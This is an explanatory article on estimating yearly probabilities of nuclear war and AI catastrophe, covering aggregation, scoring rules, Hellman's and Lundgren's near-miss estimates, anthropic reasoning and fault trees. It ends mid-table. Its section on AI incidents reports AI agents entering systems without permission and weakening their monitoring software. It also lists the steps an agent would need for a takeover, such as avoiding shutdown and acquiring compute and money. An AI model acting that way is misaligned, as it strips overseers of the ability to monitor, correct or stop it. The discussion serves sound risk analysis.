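# Estimating and comparing annual probabilities of nuclear war and AI catastrophe

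## What the estimates measure and how they become annual figures

An annual probability of catastrophe is the chance that a disaster happens within one year, given that it has not happened before. Researchers have estimated this probability for nuclear war since the Cold War, and for catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) for about two decades. Both subjects have few past cases to count. The only nuclear attacks in war were the two American bombings of Japan in August 1945, and no AI system has yet caused mass death or taken lasting control away from people. The estimates therefore come from counts of related events, from models and, above all, from the judgement of specialists and of "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

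The estimates also cover different periods and events. One researcher gives a probability per year, another a probability by 2045, and another a probability by 2100. The event may be a single nuclear explosion or human extinction. A reader needs to know which period and event each estimate covers before comparing them.

### The ladder of outcomes

The lowest threshold for nuclear weapons is nuclear use, meaning at least one weapon fired in a conflict, whatever the death toll. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that a demonstration strike or a few high-altitude detonations might kill few people, and that a war between Israel and a future nuclear-armed neighbour could ruin a region with limited physical effects elsewhere. He thinks a full-scale war between the major powers, however, could kill billions.

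Researchers usually define the more severe categories by number of deaths. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. Some participants thought that even this toll would require an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major cities. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise on threats to humanity, used a much higher threshold, the death of more than 10% of everyone alive (roughly 800 million people). The most severe category is extinction, which the tournament's organisers defined as a human population below 5,000. Scouras rejects this category for nuclear war. He says few scientists regard even nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities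 dims the sun until harvests fail, as a threat to the survival of the species.

Every war that kills 10 million people with nuclear weapons is also a case of nuclear use, so the probability can only fall as the outcome becomes more severe. The median specialist in the survey by Williams and colleagues would quadruple their forecast of a 10-million-death catastrophe if they learned that someone would deliberately detonate a nuclear weapon, outside a test, before 2030. A forecast of 5% would then rise to only about 20%.

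The severity thresholds for AI are less tidy than those for nuclear war. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a severity scale. Its top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms are hardly equivalent, and that lock-in might belong beside 100 million deaths rather than one million. A cyberattack that killed nobody could also count as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in losses. Above this major-harm level, the tournament used the same two thresholds for AI as for nuclear weapons, the deaths of 10% of humanity and extinction.

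AI could also lead to an outcome that deaths do not measure, in which people permanently lose the ability to correct or switch off the systems that run their affairs but go on living in large numbers. Definitions of existential risk can include this outcome. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) counts irrecoverable collapse short of extinction and some dystopian futures as existential risks. One forecaster's estimate of "existential risk from AI" can therefore be higher than another's estimate of extinction from AI even if the two do not disagree.

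### From a long horizon to a single year

Suppose the chance of disaster is q in every year. The chance of getting through n years is then (1 − q)^n. If P is the probability of disaster over the whole period, this must equal 1 − P, and solving for q gives the constant-risk conversion:

q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The median specialist in the 2024 survey put the probability of the 10-million-death catastrophe at 5% by 2045, about 20 years away. The formula converts this to 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or roughly 0.25% a year. Dividing 5% by 20 gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut is accurate only for small probabilities. Scouras cites the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate of a 20% yearly chance of nuclear terrorism against an American or European city. Adding that probability over ten years would give an impossible 200%, whereas compounding it gives about 90%.

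The annual figure depends heavily on which P and n are used. Williams and colleagues report two different estimates from a 2015 poll of 50 national security experts about the chance of a nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War. Their text gives a median of 5% over 25 years, which converts to 0.2% a year, while their table gives 6.8% by 2030, which they convert to 0.45% a year.

There is a deeper difficulty. If the risk differs from year to year, the correct relation is

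P = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

and any number of different sequences of yearly risks produce the same P. Take a 10% risk over the 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.14% a year. If all of it falls within one decade, it comes to about 1% a year during that decade and nothing in the other 64 years. Someone who took the even figure and applied it to the dangerous decade would put the decade's risk at 1.4% when it was really 10%.

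Spreading the risk evenly across years is debatable for nuclear war. Scouras stresses short episodes of high danger, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviets would go to war over Cuba at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at no more than 1 in 100 when he wrote about it 26 years later. Neither man was judging the chance of a war that met the 10-million-death threshold, but at 0.25% a year, the risk would take about 160 years to add up to one in three and about four years to add up to 1 in 100.

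Converting a multi-year forecast to an annual probability can still be useful when the risk is concentrated in occasional crises. If crises arrive at random and at a steady rate, someone who cannot foresee the next one should assign the same probability to every coming year. The forecasts of the tournament's nuclear specialists are roughly consistent with a steady rate. Williams and colleagues convert the specialists' median forecasts for a nuclear catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity (1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050, 8% by 2100) and get 0.11%, 0.12% and 0.11% a year. But the rate may not be steady, because arsenals, alliances and leaders change, and a war already under way between Russia and NATO would make the next year much riskier than average.

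The assumption is worse for AI because the source of the danger changes every few months. An AI system too weak to escape human control poses almost no risk of a takeover, but a successor a few years later may pose a large one. The risk could then fall again if developers learned to make such systems safe. Forecasters cannot reliably identify the dangerous years in advance, since they have been poor at timing AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave only a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. A yearly AI figure derived from a forecast to 2100 is therefore an average over years in which the risk may differ greatly.

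### Where the numbers come from

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviews the methods behind 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and finds advantages in each method. Estimates for nuclear war and AI catastrophe are mostly based on past frequency, a model of the steps leading to the event, or judgement.

Past frequency, or the base rate, is how often an event of a given kind has happened before. There have been no nuclear wars in the 81 years since 1945. That is reassuring but not very informative, because even if the true risk had been 3.6% every year, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of no nuclear war in that time. The worst outcomes have no precedent at all, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that past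 events therefore cannot supply their probability. Some researchers instead count near misses, events that could have led to the catastrophe but stopped short, and must then judge how near each one came.

A step-by-step model breaks a disaster into a sequence of events. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes the probability of a scenario as a series of conditional probabilities, one for each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. In a hypothetical example, if a serious crisis has a 5% chance of starting in any year, a crisis has a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use, and nuclear use has a 20% chance of growing into full-scale war, the yearly risk of full-scale war by this route is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.1%. Readers can criticize each step separately, but errors in the steps compound. If each of the three inputs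 were half its true value, the true risk would be 0.8%, eight times higher. The model also covers only the routes its builder thought of.

Judgement means asking people for their estimates, preferably through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting probabilities from specialists. It can use evidence that fits no formula and works for events without precedent, which is why most AI estimates rely on it. But people handle small probabilities badly. Scouras notes that individual guesses about nuclear war tend to be either 1% or 50%, a sign that intuition is coarse here. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, cite an old finding from psychology that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it, and otherwise tend to ignore it. Asking the question may therefore inflate the answer. Models of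 steps have the same problem, because for many steps the best available input is a judgement.

### Combining many answers into one

Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave, on average, a 21.5% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, if governments and companies carried on as usual. Assuming constant risk, this is about 4.7% a year, some eighteen times the 0.25% for nuclear catastrophe. Much of that gap may come from the lower threshold, and some may come from the averaging, because Saeri and colleagues report means and Williams and colleagues report medians.

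The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The median is the middle answer, with as many above it as below. For the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all k forecasters together, takes the k-th root, and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose five people put the risk of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The median is 1%, the geometric mean of odds is about 1.7%, and the mean is 9.3%, so the same answers can give headline figures that differ by a factor of nine. Without the fifth person, the mean would drop to under 2%.

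Which of these is right depends on what one thinks of the fifth person. If each of the five is equally likely to be the one who understands the matter, the mean is the correct probability, and discarding the 40% would be reckless. If extreme answers are mostly carelessness or error, the mean is badly distorted. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* supports the second view by explaining that, because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, random error tends to push an average towards 50% but does not do this to the median. A forecaster whose true opinion is 0.1%, for example, can err much further upwards than downwards. Williams and colleagues chose the median because it is transparent and resists outliers, but it would stay at 1% in the example even if the fifth person went from 40% to 99%. The geometric mean of odds responds to every answer, but a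 single forecast of exactly zero makes the result zero.

Answers in real surveys are lopsided in the same way. In the 2024 nuclear survey, the specialists' median answer was 5%, a quarter of them answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 18.5% or more. These figures imply a mean above 6%, and it may have been much higher.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 1% is not wrong if the event happens, nor right if it does not. What researchers can do is assign a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known, and see who does best over many questions. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected penalty works out as

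p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when q equals p. A rule with this property is "proper": honesty is the best strategy. The log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, is proper too. Karger and colleagues prefer it for extreme risks, because it separates small probabilities more sharply. If a disaster strikes, forecasters who had said 0.1% and 1% get Brier penalties of 0.998 and 0.980, almost the same, but log scores of −6.9 and −4.6. Anyone who had said zero scores minus infinity and can never recover.

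Even for everyday events, it takes many questions to tell a forecaster's skill from luck. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) imagines a contest between two forecasters on questions whose true probabilities are all near 50%. One knows the true probabilities, and the other is ten percentage points off on every question. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

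Rare catastrophes provide too few events to show which forecasters are accurate, whatever scoring rule is used. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual probability of nuclear war at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. After 81 years without nuclear war, the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. If a nuclear war happened next year, that year alone would favour the higher figure by ten to one, but the evidence would come too late to be of much use.

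Researchers have tried two substitutes. One is reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues advocate. Forecasters predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say, so they can be scored within days. Karger and colleagues admit that agreement between groups may only reflect a shared misconception. The other is to trust people with a good record on short-term questions. Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for such skill concerns forecasts one to six months ahead. When 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had resolved, its organisers found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on them and their views of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that had not happened.

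## Hellman's estimate of nuclear war risk from near misses

The simplest estimate of nuclear war risk uses a single fact: nobody has attacked anyone with a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since August 1945. Suppose someone begins with no idea of the annual probability q and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − q)^n, so after n quiet years that person should weight each value of q by this amount. The weighted average, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

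∫ q(1 − q)^n dq ÷ ∫ (1 − q)^n dq = 1/(n + 2)

Statisticians call this the rule of succession. For 81 years it gives 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

The upper limit on the annual risk is about 3.6%, the risk at which 81 years without nuclear war would have a one-in-twenty chance. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n for n years, or 3.7% for 81 years. It follows from setting (1 − q)^n = 0.05, where q is the annual risk, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

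Neither number takes the nature of nuclear weapons into account. The rule of succession gives the same 1.2% for a single nuclear attack as for a war that kills billions, since neither has happened since 1945, although the war must be less likely. Many statisticians prefer a different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which puts extra weight on values near 0 and 1 and halves the estimate to 0.6%. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) calculate that counting the Second World War as a nuclear war gives a historical rate of one in 72 years, but they reject the figure as a guide, partly because in 1945 only the United States had the bomb and it risked no retaliation. Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack make an annual risk of 10% very implausible, but the record is too short to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

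### A crisis over Cuba in four steps

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer who helped to invent public-key cryptography, tries to learn more from the years without nuclear war by examining their near misses. He compares each year to the toss of a coin that may be weighted, where heads means nuclear war. An observer learns little about the chance of heads from a long run of tails, but learns more if the coin once teetered on its edge before falling, as in a near miss.

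Hellman uses Concorde, the supersonic airliner, as an engineering example. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, and on deaths alone it looked like the safest aircraft in the world. But its tyres failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of those failures pierced a fuel tank. In the July 2000 crash, debris from a burst tyre ruptured a tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft came down. Anyone who had counted the earlier burst tyres and pierced tanks could have seen the danger before any fire started.

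Hellman applied this reasoning to nuclear war in a 2008 paper, and later explained it to his students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012). He was working alone, so he considered only one path to nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba. He counted three events in the 50 years from 1960 that could have caused such a crisis: the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for a missile defence system in eastern Europe. Only the deployment in Turkey led to a crisis. He had no past events to count for the later steps toward nuclear war, so he used ranges of probabilities.

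| Step | Hellman's basis | Input | Yearly risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event that could trigger a crisis | Three in 50 years | 6% a year | 6% |
| The trigger becomes a major crisis | One of the three did | 1/3 | 2% |
| The crisis leads to nuclear use | What participants in 1962 said | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Nuclear use becomes full-scale war | Judgement | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

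The final range, 0.02% to 0.5% a year, spans a factor of 25. In a statement from the same year, Hellman compared this risk to that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, assuming each plant has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure per year.

The two inputs that look most factual are also uncertain. Baum and colleagues argue that Hellman should have used ranges for them too, because with slightly different luck the same half-century might have produced one trigger or five. Three events in 50 years would be unsurprising at any true rate between roughly 1% and 18% a year. Deciding what counts as a trigger also takes judgement. Another analyst might exclude the missile defence plan, which did not lead to a crisis over Cuba, or add episodes that Hellman left out.

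Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every nuclear war that could start somewhere other than Cuba. It is a lower bound only if his inputs for Cuba are not too high, and the third input depends on how close the world came to war in 1962.

### October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, blockaded the island and prepared to invade it. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even, which fits the upper part of Hellman's range. Bundy, one of his advisers, gave an estimate of 1 in 100, well below that range. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled that he and others had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman gives less weight to Bundy's and Dillon's views because there were things they did not know at the time.

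On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain believed that a world war might already have started and ordered the torpedo armed, but another officer calmed him down. The Americans also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons for use against a landing. Kennedy and most of his advisers had at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, said decades later that the invaders would almost surely have been attacked with nuclear weapons.

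Hellman suggests a chance of around 25% that the captain would have used the torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. He does not claim this figure is precise, and Baum and colleagues cite a conflicting account in which the second officer did help calm the captain but the submarine never came close to firing. An analyst could therefore put the chance of nuclear use in this incident at one in four or almost zero, depending on which account they believe.

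Kennedy's odds are no more reliable. He did not know about the torpedoes either, which suggests that his figure was too low. But he spoke only of "war" and may have meant a conventional one, which suggests that his figure was too high as an estimate of nuclear use. Hellman notes that the participants could have meant either a conventional or a full-scale nuclear war, and treats the two possibilities as roughly cancelling out.

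Using Bundy's figure of 1% as the lower end of the third input would reduce the bottom of Hellman's final range from 0.02% to 0.002% a year. Hellman recalls in his later chapter that he used 1% in 2008, but his handout, the news report *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) and Baum and colleagues all give the figure as 10%.

### From a chain of steps to an order of magnitude

By 2020 Hellman had set the chain aside for a simpler argument, partly on the advice of Scouras. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), Hellman rules out an annual risk of 10%, because at that rate the chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war would have been less than 1 in 500. He also rules out 0.1%, because it would mean that the world could continue its present policies for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That leaves 1% a year as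 the nearest power of ten, with a range from about 0.3% to 3%. He adds that the vast majority of the roughly 1,000 people he had informally polled over ten years found 10% too high and 0.1% too low.

This estimate is twice the top of his 2008 range, mostly because he changed his method. In 2008 he looked only at Cuba and chose cautious inputs to avoid seeming alarmist. Later he tried to make his estimate as accurate as he could and to cover every route to war.

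The case against an annual risk of 10% is strong because it rests only on the absence of nuclear war, while the case against 0.1% depends on a judgment about how likely crises are to end in one. Hellman estimates that if a crisis like that of 1962 occurs every 66 years, there would be about 15 in 1,000 years, and he doubts that the world would survive so many. If each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all 15 would be 21%. With Bundy's 1%, it would be 86%, and an annual risk of 0.1% would look too high rather than too low.

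Hellman's own figures are hard to reconcile with an annual risk of 1%. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) puts the chance that such a crisis leads to full-scale war at more than 10%. One crisis every 60 years with a 10% chance of war gives an annual risk of about 0.17%. For these crises alone to produce a 1% annual risk, about 60% of them would have to end in full-scale war. Smaller crises and accidents could make up the difference. Hellman lists many of them but leaves estimating their contribution to future studies.

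Hellman's estimate of 1% a year applies to the period before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He compares that risk to playing Russian roulette with the world once every 15 years. In October 2022 he judged that the war had raised the risk to the equivalent of playing once a year, which implies a yearly risk of about one in six. At that level, the chance of three years without a nuclear war is still 58%, so a few such years would do little to confirm or refute his estimate.

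Hellman and Cerf (2021), in *An existential discussion*, disagree about whether anyone needs a numerical estimate of the risk. Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, thinks that most people find mathematical arguments confusing, that interested parties can twist an estimate to suit their case, and that the examples of sheer luck are alarming enough. Hellman replies that without a number there is no way to choose between the views of two former defense secretaries, one who expected to rely on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity" and one who believed it would destroy nations. Cerf's position may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to worry, but it is of little use for comparing nuclear war with another danger that also seems unacceptable.

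### Lundgren and the false alarm of 1983

Hellman's range of 10% to 50% for a crisis does not account for the peaceful end of the 1962 crisis. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, accounts for it with Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence. He averages Bundy's 1% with the midpoint of Kennedy's range to get a starting estimate of about 21% for nuclear war in 1962. His model assumes that such a war would first have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba. None happened, which lowers the estimate to 11.5%. He then assumes that all the other Cold War crises combined were as dangerous as the 1962 crisis. Since those also ended without nuclear war, he estimates a 14.3% chance of war from crises over the whole Cold War.

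In Lundgren's estimates, technical mishaps are more dangerous than crises, largely because of one Soviet false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system signalled five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had no hard evidence, and standard procedure did not allow him to say so. But the system had been running for only a few months, and he thought it illogical for the United States to attack with just five missiles. Sunlight had triggered the satellite's sensors. Lundgren estimates a 40% chance that nuclear war would have followed if Petrov had not called the alarm false. He later lowers this to 30%, because some false alarms never reach the top leadership.

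To work out the risk from mishaps in general, Lundgren weights them by how easily someone might mistake them for an attack. Missile warnings count for most, because leaders would have 15 minutes or less to decide whether they were real. The weights add up to 100 units. Before looking at the evidence, he gives each unit a 10% chance of causing a mistake, which in his model is like having already seen half a mistake in five units. He treats the Petrov alarm as the only real mistake, and this gives

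(0.5 + 1) / (5 + 100) = 1.4% per unit

He combines this with the chance that a mistake leads to war, mostly between 10% and 80% depending on the circumstances, and gets a 34.9% chance of war by mishap during the Cold War. Without the Petrov incident, the figure is 14.6%.

Lundgren admits that the Soviet command arguably made no mistake that night, because Petrov's job was to judge alarms and he judged this one correctly. On that view, more than half of the estimated risk from mishaps disappears.

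The length of the list, by contrast, has little effect on the total risk. If historians discovered another 100 units of similar mishaps, all harmless, the chance per unit would fall by about half, to 1.5/205, or 0.7%, but there would be about twice as many units, so the total would be almost the same. The estimate therefore depends little on Lundgren's assumption that the Soviet side had as many mishaps as the American side, from which he inferred most of his list. But a list of 20 mishaps and a list of 200 would also give similar answers, unless someone judged that a second incident had gone as far as Petrov's.

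Lundgren estimates that crises and mishaps together created a 44.3% chance of nuclear war during the Cold War. He then adds the chance that a conventional war between great powers would have turned nuclear, and allows for the possibility that a crisis could have come in the later, more dangerous years. This brings the total to 60.9%. Spread over the 66 years from 1945, that is about 1.4% a year, but Lundgren assigns all of it to the 44 years of the Cold War, which makes 2.1% a year. When he halves or doubles each of his ten main assumptions, whichever lowers the risk, the total drops to 16.4%, or about 0.3% a year over 66 years. The opposite choices raise it to 94.7%, or about 4.4% a year. These figures describe the past, so an estimate for 2026 would require a judgment about how much of the Cold War danger remains.

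### Sixty incidents and no total

Baum and colleagues, working for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, compiled what may be the largest list of near misses. It has 60 incidents, including the Second World War itself, and they sort the ways nuclear war could start into 14 scenarios. Their model builds on Hellman's chain and an earlier model of false alarms. It could produce a total probability, but they decline to give one, saying that it would take considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken because historians disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. Some historians believe that many of them came very close, and at least one argues that nothing since 1945 has.

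Counting near misses improves on the bare record of years without nuclear war only if someone also judges how near each one came. Excluding the Second World War, the list has 59 incidents over about 73 years, or 0.81 a year. None led to nuclear war, so the rule of succession gives the next one a 1/61 chance of doing so, or 1.6%. Multiplying the two gives 1.3% a year. Applying the rule directly to 73 years without nuclear war gives 1/75, which is also 1.3%. The two methods agree for a list of any reasonable length, because more incidents without a war mean that each one was less dangerous. If each of the 59 incidents had a 1% chance of ending in war, the annual risk was about 0.8%, compared with about 0.08% if each had a 0.1% chance.

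Secrecy makes that judgement harder. The public learned of the Soviet submarines' nuclear torpedoes only 40 years after the crisis, and other incidents may still be in closed archives. Andrew Bennett, writing on case studies of nuclear risk, suggests that a fuller list of close calls could help set a lower bound on the risk, since there have presumably been more than the public knows about. This would be right if every incident had a known minimum chance of ending in war, but without such a minimum, a newly declassified mishap that ended harmlessly is evidence of both danger and safety.

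The famous cases are ambiguous in the same way. In a near miss, at least one of a nuclear command system's layers of protection fails and another holds. Someone who focuses on the failure will point out that Petrov acted on a gut feeling and that a different officer might have passed the alarm on, while someone who focuses on the layer that held will say that the Soviet Union put a person in that bunker so that a faulty satellite could not start a war. A single incident cannot show which view is right. Repeated incidents could if they tested the same safeguard, but those on the lists are too varied.

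Governments also change their systems after near misses. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after 1962, and both later put locks on more of their weapons to prevent unauthorised use. If such measures work, an estimate based on the early Cold War overstates the present risk. Hellman responds that the two later triggers on his list would not have occurred if leaders had learned from the first.

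Some later changes raised the risk of nuclear war, so old incidents do not necessarily overstate today's risk. During the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union came under pressure to launch their missiles on warning, before incoming warheads could destroy them. Lundgren estimates that a crisis like the one in 1962 would have had a 36.9% chance of ending in nuclear war under these conditions, compared with 14.1% for the actual crisis.

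### Whether survivors can trust their own history

Another objection is that even a complete history would mislead, because nobody can look back on their own extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, set this out with a simple model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity would have survived it. Among the histories that leave someone alive to study them, the proportion containing the catastrophe is

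PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give no confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone. Their argument mainly concerns natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Baum and colleagues apply it to nuclear war and think it points to a risk higher than the historical frequency.

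The effect would be small for most nuclear wars. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving, the formula would give 47% instead of the true 50%. The effect also cannot explain why there has been no limited nuclear war since 1945, because one bomb on one city would have left billions of people alive to record it.

A more basic reply is that survivors can still learn from a past without extinction, even though *Anthropic Shadow* shows that they will always find one. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* gives an example with two equally likely kinds of world. A cold war has a 99% chance of causing extinction in the dangerous kind and a 10% chance in the safer kind. People who find themselves alive after a cold war should therefore favour the safer world by 90 to 1, because the chance of surviving was 90% there and 1% in the dangerous world.

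Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but the two main theories both give odds of 90 to 1 in this example, though they start from different probabilities. One treats a person as a random pick from everyone who ever lives in the actual world. The other also gives extra weight to worlds with more people in them. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, also rejects the claim that estimates from the historical record are biased because extinction can't be observed.

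The reply looks right about nuclear war. In a very dangerous world, probably nobody would be left to examine the record, so the fact that somebody is examining it is some evidence that the world is safer.

### Counting AI incidents

AI has also had near misses. In 2026, companies published cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, entered computer systems without permission or weakened the software meant to monitor them. To estimate a yearly probability of catastrophe from such cases, an analyst would need a known path from incident to catastrophe, a measure of exposure and reasonably stable conditions.

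Nuclear warheads exist, crews stand ready to launch them, and a false alarm that got past every check could end in a real attack. Historians know where this path leads, though they dispute how far along it the Petrov alarm went. There is no agreed path to an AI takeover. An agent that disables its monitoring has removed one safeguard, but to take lasting control it would also have to avoid being shut down, obtain computing power and money, defeat people who were trying to stop it, and perhaps take other steps that nobody has thought of. Hellman could at least consider what Kennedy's advisers believed would come next. Specialists can disagree about whether an AI incident was two steps from disaster, ten steps away, or an ordinary software fault.

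Hellman could use years to measure exposure, the number of opportunities for something to go wrong, because the number of nuclear states and the number of serious crises change slowly. The number of tasks that people give to AI agents can multiply within a year. Suppose that agents caused 20 incidents in 10 million tasks one year and 60 incidents in 100 million tasks the next. The number of incidents would triple, but the rate per task would fall by 70%. Calculating this rate would require companies to publish the number of tasks and to report every incident of a given kind instead of choosing which to disclose. Even then, tasks may be the wrong unit, because a million small jobs by a weak agent might carry less risk of catastrophe than one long job by an agent that can hide what it does.

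The lack of stable conditions is the most serious problem. The danger from AI changes with each generation of systems, whereas a submarine captain with a nuclear torpedo would face much the same choice today as in 1962. The rule of succession illustrates the problem, because its estimate depends on the starting date. Counting from 1956, when the field of AI got its name, there have been 70 years without an AI catastrophe, and the rule gives 1.4% a year. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, there have been four, and it gives about 17%. Neither starting date is obviously right, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament also disagreed about which past period to use for a base rate.

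Analysts can still use incident counts to answer narrower questions. Hellman suggests that analysts of nuclear risk might estimate only how often major crises occur, since at least one has happened, rather than the probability of war. AI developers could similarly measure how often a given model tries to get around its monitoring on a given kind of task. Hellman also thinks that finding weak points is at least as important as calculating the odds. Concorde's operators could have fitted stronger tyres without knowing the probability of a crash, and a company whose AI agent has switched off a monitor can remove the permission that allowed this.

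## Estimates that multiply a chain of steps

Hellman's 2008 estimate multiplied four numbers and covered only a crisis over Cuba. Researchers have since built more detailed chains for nuclear war and AI. In 2013, three researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute modelled how a false alarm could start a war between the United States and Russia. In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument that AI could permanently take power from humanity into six premises and gave each a probability. Both estimates multiply several probabilities, but the nuclear researchers could take some of theirs from military records.

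### The path of a false alarm

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the yearly probability that the United States or Russia wrongly concludes it is under nuclear attack and launches nuclear weapons in response. The estimate counts any such launch, whatever the death toll, but excludes deliberate first strikes and launches that no leader ordered.

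They set out the possible routes to a launch as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how a nuclear reactor might fail. The disaster is at the top, and the events that could cause it are below. Events joined by an AND gate must all happen, so their probabilities multiply. An OR gate needs only one of its events to happen, so their rates add. In this tree, a mistaken launch can happen in quiet times OR during a crisis. Either way, there must be a false alarm AND officers must pass it up to the country's leaders AND the leaders must decide to launch.

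Barrett and colleagues treat the alarms as a Poisson process, the standard mathematical description of independent events that happen at a constant average rate. If the rate is x a year, the chance of at least one event in t years is

1 − e^(−xt)

If only a fraction p of alarms leads to a launch, launches also form a Poisson process, with rate xp. The total launch rate is therefore the rate of each kind of alarm multiplied by the probabilities of its later steps, summed over all kinds of alarm.

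Suppose an American satellite detects a hot plume that looks like it came from a missile. Officers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, hold a "missile display conference" to investigate. Most alarms go no further. If a second system, such as radar, seems to confirm the launch, the officers call a "threat assessment conference". If they then have high confidence in the warning, they call a "missile attack conference" and brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before incoming warheads could prevent a coordinated response. The president might have up to half an hour if the missiles came from Russian territory, but almost no time if they came from a submarine near the coast.

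A false alarm has fewer checks to pass during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that both satellites and radar must report an attack in quiet times, but that either is enough in a crisis. They also assume that in a crisis a minor alarm becomes dangerous if officers cannot explain it in time. If officers take y minutes on average to explain an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y). With y at 3.5 minutes, the most likely value in the model, this chance is 1% when leaders have 16 minutes. It is 40% when they have 3.25 minutes, which Barrett and colleagues treat as the most likely figure for American leaders facing a submarine attack in a crisis.

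### Recorded inputs and guesses

The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983. The later steps have little or no data behind them.

| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minor alarms (missile display conferences) | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Serious alarms (threat assessment conferences) | None or two a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
| A crisis between the two countries | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's count of Cold War events |
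| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The crisis of 1962 |
| A serious alarm reaches the leaders | Lower the more alarms there have been | A formula for events with no known case |
| Leaders launch in quiet times | One in three on average | One case, in 1995 |
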